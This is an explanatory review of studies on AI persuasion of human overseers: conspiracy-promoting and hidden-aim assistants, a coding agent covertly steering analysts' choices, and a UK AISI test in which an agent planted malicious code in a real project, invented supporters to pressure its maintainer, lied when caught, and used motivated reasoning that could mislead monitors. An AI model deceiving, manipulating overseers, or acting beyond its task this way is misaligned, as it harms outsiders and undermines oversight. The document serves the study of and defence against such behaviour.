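The instruction to be accurate worked partly because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size. This supports the earlier point that a case built from true facts can mislead. The instruction also helps only if the model follows it.

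In a fourth experiment, the researchers allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a capable model resist such instructions, at least in this setting.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Average belief, which had risen from about 55 to 69, fell to about 49, below where it had started. But these corrections relied on already knowing which claims were false. Overseers would have to find that out themselves, and checking a few claims may not be enough.

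For example, standard GPT-4o made about 13 substantive claims per conversation, and nearly a quarter of its claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Suppose three claims out of 13 are false and an overseer checks three at random. The probability of missing all the false ones is:

10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11 ≈ 0.42

The overseer would find nothing wrong 42% of the time, and might then trust the other ten claims more.

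### When the AI has a hidden aim

The AI in these experiments argued openly for a position, but Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI assistants with hidden goals. They gave 233 participants imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each participant talked to one of three assistants: a neutral one, one with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, or one with those instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

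In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral assistant, 28% and 36%, but both are well below 60%. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one.

Giving the assistant the list of tactics did not lead participants to make more harmful choices, but it may have made them more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the assistant with the list, compared with 13% for the one without it. Most people still described both as helpful. No real money or relationship was at stake, so people may have thought less carefully than they would about decisions in their own lives.

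In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none. A harmful aim doubled the odds that a participant's belief would move in the harmful direction. For example, if the chance would otherwise have been 25% (odds of 1 to 3), doubling the odds would raise it to 40% (2 to 3).

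Shen and colleagues also tried four existing automatic methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language. Only one of the nine scores these methods produced, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly. An AI monitor that looks for guilt trips or false urgency in an agent's messages could therefore miss the ones that influence an overseer most. Language models that read a conversation and predicted the person's new belief did better, but their predictions were still often far off.

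### People argue less with a machine

Most overseers know they are dealing with an AI, and this might make them easier to persuade. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants talked with an AI about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

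Many people thought an AI could not be persuaded, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Arguing strengthens people's own views because they have to think of reasons for them. Tomaino reports that participants argued more, and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank, when the researchers told them the AI could change its mind or gave them the goal of persuading it. The AI also had no advantage when it sent a single message that participants could not reply to.

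Overseers might therefore benefit from being told to argue against whatever the AI recommends. This has not been tested for work with a right answer, and arguing has its own risk. When consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answer to a business problem, the model defended it harder, according to the business school MIT Sloan.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

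All these experiments put people into a conversation about the topic on which the AI was trying to influence them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it as they would use ChatGPT. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot brought up universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally, and argued against the user's view of it. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

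| Change in the intended direction | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was small, and its plausible range starts at zero. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities.

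The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't explain the whole difference between the covert and overt effects. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received any of the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the entire effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.07 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still about a fifth of the overt effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with the sentences that mentioned basic income totaling a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

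The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately, whereas a covert argument might have come weeks earlier, so the timing favoured the overt conversation. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to make its argument within the last day, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14 standard deviations. This group was self-selected, but the estimate suggests that people had forgotten or discounted some of what they had read.

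The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A more forceful chatbot might have changed more minds, but it would probably also have made people more suspicious.

The experiment could understate what a determined company might achieve. Velez and colleagues gave the models only a restrained instruction and did not train them to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Covert persuasion on abortion or immigration would probably be harder.

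### Do the experiments exaggerate the danger?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI is less persuasive in the world than in experiments, because otherwise its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, but they lost heavily and did worse than the polls had predicted. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models found that none had gained much of an audience.

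The election is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement is also very different from a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted.

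Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The AI figure includes the cost of reaching people, which campaigns would still have to pay.

Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, also gives the real world more weight than the laboratory. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional. This estimate covers much more than debating, including building relationships and shaping public opinion, so it can be consistent with AI's victory over the debaters.

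But Linch points out that ethical rules may make experiments understate what AI can do. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts reportedly did better than 98% of users, while contractors in an OpenAI test had rated the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests used different measures, so this gap is only suggestive. The Reddit accounts also claimed false identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor, which most experiments would not allow.

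Some of the concern is about future systems. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) accepts that AI's persuasive ability is now within the human range but expects that it could soon exceed that of the best humans. Neither the midterms nor experiments on current models can settle whether this forecast is right.

For oversight, the best reply to the sceptics is that an AI system at work, unlike a campaign, doesn't have to compete for attention, because its overseer has to read what it writes. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that decision makers may be unable to avoid AI's influence even if they try, because AI could also influence their allies and supply much of the information they see. This argument assumes that people will rely on AI far more heavily than most do now.

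### A con artist or a flood of facts?

Little of AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from a con artist's methods, such as gaining trust, playing on a strong desire and hurrying the victim. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its lead. The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics did not increase harmful choices either.

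However, Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the models to persuade with information, because this had worked best in earlier research. Their experiments show that AI can beat skilled humans by making many claims, but they don't show that it would be less persuasive using a con artist's methods. The AI in the romance-baiting trial won people's trust, and the Reddit accounts used invented life stories to claim authority. This is direct evidence that AI can use such methods, though neither study separated the effect of trust or false identity from that of everything else the AI wrote.

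*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them why. An AI that was exceptionally good at finding such actions could be exceptionally persuasive without manipulating anyone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it identifies a problem that checks for dishonesty would miss. For example, an agent could truthfully tell a busy programmer that a change will save a day's work, even if the change is bad for the company.

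For short text conversations, the evidence favours the explanation that AI persuades by presenting many facts. This may change over weeks or months, because trust has time to grow, but few experiments have tested this yet.

### Why voters are poor stand-ins for overseers

Some differences should make overseers harder to persuade than the people in these experiments. Overseers can test much of what they judge, whereas participants could not test a policy like universal basic income. Overseers may also know the subject well. But in the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). Costello and colleagues also found that better-educated people were only slightly harder to persuade.

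Other differences could make overseers easier to persuade. They often ask the AI to explain its work, so it gets a chance to persuade them, which the covert chatbot seldom had. They may talk to the same system every day, so it matters less that the effect of a single conversation fades. The persuasion also only has to last until they approve an action. If an agent persuades someone to approve deleting a database, the database is deleted even if that person would have changed their mind a week later.

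The outcomes also differ, and a 13-point shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into a number of wrong approvals. A reviewer who was 90% sure that code was faulty might become 77% sure and still reject it, while the same shift might lead a reviewer who was close to undecided to approve it.

The tie with the debaters suggests that limiting how much an AI can write in support of its own recommendation would be a simple way to partly protect overseers. The AI could still mislead them, since the slowed-down version persuaded people about as well as a coached debater, and a short case may leave out something the overseer needs to know. But an overseer can check most of 12 claims more easily than most of 37, and a company could set the limit without detecting whether the AI is trying to mislead anyone.

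## Professional analysts and a coding agent with randomly assigned preferences

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 50 professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, October 2026). Each analyst worked with a coding agent that secretly favoured one side of every important decision. The analysts are much closer to overseers than the voters in most persuasion experiments are, because judging evidence is their job.

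### The farming cooperative

Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, the cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

The participants specialised in causal inference, which means working out cause and effect from data. They needed this skill because farms had chosen whether to join the service. If the enrolled farms did better, the advice might have helped them, or they might have been better run from the start. Participants had about an hour with Claude Code to estimate the service's effect, give a range of uncertainty and make a recommendation.

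They had to make four analytical choices along the way, and both options were defensible each time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost | A farm can raise its yield by spending more |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences | The methods rest on different assumptions |
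| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership | The service may suit the farms that chose it better than the rest |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production | Large farms may benefit more or less than small ones |

These choices can determine the recommendation. Suppose productivity rises from 100 to 106 on enrolled farms and from 96 to 100 on the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other farms' gain of 4 from the enrolled farms' gain of 6. The estimated effect is 2, or about 2%, so the board should end the service. Levels adjustment starts with the 6% gap between the two groups after the service has started and subtracts whatever other differences between the farms can explain. If farm size explains one percentage point, the remaining 5% is enough to extend the service.

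The first method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the advice. The second assumes that the analyst has accounted for every important difference between them. Reasonable analysts can disagree about which assumption is safer.

For each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the experiment, explains that the agent received these preferences in hidden instructions, which also required it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent therefore made an honest case for one side but rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

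### What 86% agreement means

Across the four analytical choices, participants went with the agent's preference in 86% of decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a randomly assigned preference would match a participant's choice half the time.

The researchers also report a shift of 72 percentage points, which describes the same result in another way. To see how the two are related, imagine 100 analysts choosing a measure of productivity, with the agent favouring each option for half of them. These invented numbers reproduce the experiment's average:

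| The agent favoured | Chose yield per hectare | Chose yield per operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yield per hectare (50 analysts) | 43 | 7 |
| Yield per operating cost (50 analysts) | 7 | 43 |

Of the 100 analysts, 86 agreed with the agent (43 in each group). The share who chose yield per hectare was 86% when the agent favoured it and 14% when it did not, so the agent's preference shifted the choice by 72 percentage points.

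The shift better indicates how many choices the agent decided. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, 72 of these 100 analysts would follow it whichever option it favored. The other 28 would make the same choice regardless, and the coin flip would match half of them by chance. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86.

Even 72 points is a very large effect. A magician's position force, which relies on one card being easiest to reach, shifted the choices of about 27 people in 100. The comparison is loose because the agent could give reasons, while the magician only laid out cards.

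### A much smaller effect on the recommendation

The agent's preference on the final question shifted the recommendation by only 17 percentage points, meaning that analysts' recommendations matched it about 58% or 59% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the agent may have had no direct influence on the recommendation. The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend something their own estimate did not support, but this too could have been chance.

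The smaller effect makes sense, since by this stage each analyst had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced how they calculated it. In an additional analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and a prediction rule based on 50 people may work less well on the next 50. If the figure is roughly right, an overseer who examined the recommendation closely but accepted the earlier choices without checking them would have scrutinized the wrong step. An AI system with a preference for extending the service could argue honestly for levels adjustment when the analyst was choosing a method, and wouldn't need to argue for the extension itself.

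### Views that analysts dropped

When the agent disagreed with a position that participants had already taken, they switched to its side in 60% of cases. They changed their minds in only about 7% of cases when it agreed with them, a difference of 53 points.

The 60% figure is probably based on a few dozen decisions at most, because the agent gave its view before the analysts did in 77% of decisions. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet at that point. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

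KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but the agent gave arguments along with its opinion, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of speaking first. The participants may also have decided that neither option was worth a long debate. The researchers leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

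### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were partly right, since the agent's direct influence on the recommendation was small. But the agent most strongly influenced the four choices the recommendation was based on, which the question did not cover. Participants who had followed the agent every time were just as confident in their recommendation as the others.

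When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, takes this to mean that participants were passing off Claude's analysis as their own, apparently unconsciously.

That goes further than the evidence. People asked to justify a statistical method will normally talk about the method, not about who suggested it, and a good argument is still good when someone else repeats it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately, whereas in choice blindness people defend a choice they never made.

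The result does show that readers can learn little from a written justification about where a decision came from. A manager who read these explanations would have found sensible reasons for using difference-in-differences, but usually no sign that a coin flip had led the agent to suggest it. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

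Suspicion did not help participants much either. Six guessed that the experiment was about AI's influence on people, but none of them suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

### The case for following the agent

Most research on overreliance tests whether people accept wrong answers. In this experiment, neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst who knows little about farming and has an hour to finish can reasonably accept a sound argument for one of two sound methods. People take advice in the same way from colleagues, who also have arbitrary preferences.

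The agent was also useful. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the analysts who used AI.

The difference in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few analysts. A result of 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%, but even 28% is far above 6%. However, the researchers did not assign people to this group at random. The 11 analysts may have been less skilled, less motivated or different in some other way, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement was due to the agent.

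Still, a company that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well get slower work with more mistakes. The agent seems to have helped analysts with questions that have a right answer, such as whether the code works, and steered them on questions that don't. An overseer who sees that help may become more willing to accept the steering.

AI assistants can also steer people when one option really is worse. Sabour and colleagues tested assistants with hidden aims, and these shifted preferences towards harmful options by at most 38 points, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The smaller shift may mean people resist more when there is something wrong to notice, but the two experiments used different people, tasks and measures.

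### Limits of the experiment

A sample of 50 people is enough to establish a 72-point effect, because each person made four choices and the coin flips were random. It is too small to settle the weaker results, including the effect on the recommendation.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting result. The delay hardly matters for the main finding, which comes from a simple comparison and is far too large to depend on the choice of statistical method. It is more of a concern for results near the borderline of statistical significance.

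Applying the result to ordinary work is harder. The agent had instructions to take a side, and an agent without such instructions might volunteer fewer opinions. The study used only one task and synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the answer. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow Claude. They might know, for example, that yield per hectare is misleading in a year of high fertiliser prices.

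Anthropic also sells the agent it was testing, so it has an interest in the comparison that makes the agent look fast and accurate. The finding about influence is more credible because it does not help sell the agent.

### Why experience did not reliably help

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably predict who would resist the agent. They may still matter. Everyone in the experiment had relevant training and most people followed the agent most of the time, so there was little variation to explain, and a modest benefit from experience could easily have gone undetected.

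Expertise will probably also help less here than elsewhere. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science use an AI agent on a real company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Their knowledge helped because there were errors to find. At Greenfields, an expert who checked the agent's argument for difference-in-differences would have found it sound.

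The same may be true of trust. A sceptic who ignores the agent's authority and judges only its argument will still hear a good case for one option, and may never hear the case for the other.

Experience can also make people better at explaining a judgement without making the judgement more independent. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses. The prices influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

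### One model's preferences in many teams

Random preferences would partly cancel out across many analysts, since half would hear the case for each option. Models' own preferences are more consistent. When run without assigned preferences, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose experts are evenly divided between two methods and 20 teams study the same question. If the teams work independently, about 10 will use each method, and readers will see that the choice is disputed. If all 20 use an agent that favours one method, and they follow it 86% of the time, about 17 will use that method. Readers might take this for a consensus when it mostly reflects one model's preference. The real number could be lower, because an ordinary agent might argue less insistently than the one in the experiment.

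Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that this could also affect AI safety research. If teams use a model to help decide how to test that same model, the model's preferences could influence the verdict, even if nobody intended this.

How far this has already happened depends on how many researchers use the same agent. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that only 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 regularly used coding agents, but 86% of those users used Claude Code. Among economists, 39% used coding agents. The survey recruited people by offering access to Claude, so it may overstate these shares, though use has probably grown since.

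Using agents from several companies might restore some variety. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents identical samples of financial data and asked whether the data could be used to time investments. With neutral instructions, the three agents reached a positive conclusion 38%, 46% and 68% of the time. Disagreement like this would at least show people that the data allow more than one answer, though agents that agree could still share a bias.

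### Remedies that still need testing

The researchers suggest that agents could make each decision point visible, present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also suggest that analysts could state their assumptions, and that organisations could decide which choices need independent human judgement and set aside time for it.

The experiment did not test any of these remedies, but other researchers have tested similar ones on people who judge AI output.

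Having the agent present both sides is a natural remedy, because its influence seems to have come from arguing for only one. But this relies on the agent to argue equally well for both. An agent with a preference could make a strong case for one option and a dull one for the other, and an analyst new to the subject might not notice.

Asking analysts for their view first may help less than it seems. In this experiment, people who had already taken a position still dropped it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. The agent might also adopt the analyst's view. In the experiment with financial data, a single added sentence changed the agents' conclusions. The agent Opus reached a positive conclusion 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a real signal, and 32% of the time when told that timing was very unlikely to work. An analyst who shares a hunch could therefore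 mistake the agent's agreement for independent support. Writing the hunch down where the agent can't read it would avoid this problem and leave a record to compare with the final choice.

Turner recommends giving the agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also thinks that before analysts put their names on an analysis, they should know how the alternatives would change its conclusions.

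At Greenfields, an analyst could have found this out by having a coding agent run every possible analysis. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, which the agent could run quickly. If 15 cleared the board's threshold, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If eight did, the board would learn that the recommendation depended on choices the data could not settle. This check would work even if the analyst had agreed with everything the agent said, but it would miss a fifth choice that the agent had made without mentioning it.

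## An AI agent that pressured a software maintainer

Researchers told the agent in the Greenfields experiment to take sides but stay honest. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AISI, another AI agent deceived strangers without being told to. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Maintainers decide which changes go into software. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, they are often unpaid volunteers.

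### A test that reached real people

UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the conditions differed from those of any public product. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

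In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but they are not independent cases because most came from one agent's sustained effort.

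According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, that agent ran for 34.5 hours. It searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would download a program by one of them, and that it could get into the network by making a malicious change to that program.

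A mistake by AISI may have contributed. In the two most serious runs, the instructions ruled out the intended way into the network, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct.

### One warning and two false witnesses

The agent hid its malicious code behind a plausible bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the code by chance. Reuters (2026) reports that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects that would improve his CV. He warned on the project's page that the change contained malware.

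The agent replied from the account that had proposed the change and insisted that the change was harmless. It then used a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" claimed to be a user of the program who wanted the change and had reviewed it independently. Gooding reports that the agent timed the comments from the two accounts to look unconnected. The agent also sent messages under other false names urging the maintainer to accept the change, but AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them.

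Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He tested the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion, and stood by his accusation. Once exposed, the agent altered the code and claimed to have left the malicious part in by accident after private testing, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer agreed with Demir and rejected the change.

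AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Demir was shocked to learn that he had been arguing with an AI, because he had taken the lying as a sign that his opponent was human.

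### Telling the agent that its target was real

Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). During the attack, however, the agent had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code, to find out whether this mistake explained its behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

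An agent on a long task works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it simply resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 additions. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.)

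They then added a section telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition had far more effect than the information.

An overseer who asks an agent whether a plan would hurt anyone may therefore get a correct answer that does not predict what the agent will do. The agent's reasoning can also be misleading. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human developers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 types of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue its task.

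Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they didn't have the information about Mythos 5's training they needed to test this. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor. After a similar incident in one of its own tests, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

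### Whether other models would do the same

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% |
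| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% |

The low scores are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Anthropic's newer models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The AISI researchers say they cannot confidently separate the two explanations.

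The high score for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently if it took the outsiders to be real, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

### The xz Utils affair

Human attackers had probably used false supporters in the same way a few years earlier. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it unpaid and largely alone. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the project.

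From April 2022, people nobody seemed to know complained on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow. One accused him of choking the project and asked why he would not hand it over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Another said he was sorry to hear it but the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin hand over some of the work. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

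In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz Utils with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran it, and then urged Linux distributors to adopt it. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was or proved that the complainers belonged to the same operation, though security researchers generally think they did. It is unclear how much the complaints mattered, because Collin had already been working with Jia Tan, whose contributions gave him a good reason to share the work.

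### What the two campaigns had in common

| | xz Utils | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| False supporters | Apparent bystanders called for a new maintainer | An invented engineer vouched for the change |
| Urgency | Complaints about months of delay | Repeated demands to accept the change |
| Appeal to duty | The maintainer was failing the project's users | A supposed user said the change would help |
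| Groundwork | More than two years of mostly useful contributions | One bug fix from a new account |
| Duration | About two and a half years | 34.5 hours |
| Request | A share of control over the project | Approval of one change |
| Result | The attacker released a backdoor | The maintainer refused |

False supporters exploit Stajano and Wilson's herd principle, as accomplices in a rigged card game do. The complainers in the xz affair appealed to duty much more strongly than the agent did. They told a tired volunteer that he was letting people down, while the agent's invented user said only that the update would be useful.

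The largest difference was patience. The xz campaign lasted about 600 times as long as the agent's run, and Jia Tan used that time to build a record of real work. The agent's accounts had no such record, so a cautious maintainer had more reason to distrust them. This agent did not try to build one, though an agent that worked for months could.

A campaign like Jia Tan's takes years of skilled human labour, so few groups could run many at once. Anyone with enough computing power could send AI agents to hundreds of projects simultaneously. As with Herley's scammers, cheap labour would make it worthwhile to approach targets who will probably refuse.

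### Willing to deceive, but how often does it work?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell the AI to change people's minds. In this incident, nobody asked the model to deceive anyone, so it is direct evidence that a model may deceive a gatekeeper when doing so seems to help with its task. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely this behaviour is under other conditions.

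Researchers can learn almost nothing from this incident about how often the pressure would succeed. One maintainer refused, but that could happen even if the tactic worked nine times in ten. Researchers would need to see about 60 failures in a row to be fairly confident that it worked less than 5% of the time. The simulated challenges can't provide this evidence, because an AI played the people in them. Mythos 5's score of 60% is a rate of attempts, not of successes. The only sign that the false supporters influenced anyone is Demir's recollection that they made him doubt himself.

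The maintainer also differed from an overseer at work, who usually knows which account belongs to the agent and who their colleagues are. That should make false supporters easier to spot. But an agent might still report that two other AI reviewers had approved its code when it had instructed both itself.

### The checks that worked, and the luck

Demir exposed the agent by examining what the code did. Counting opinions would have misled him, since two accounts defended the change and he was the only critic. Claude's second opinion was useful, even though Claude and the agent both ran on Anthropic's models, because Demir asked for it in a separate conversation that the agent did not control. He also ran his test in an isolated environment. Gooding reports that the test briefly gave the agent control there, so it could have caused harm on an unprotected computer.

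Luck played a large part. Demir found the change because he was short of work experience, and he might easily have picked another project. The maintainer might have rejected the change even without his warning. UK AISI's alert was also partly lucky, because the institute wasn't monitoring the agents' actions in real time and caught this one only because it used Tor. The institute acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

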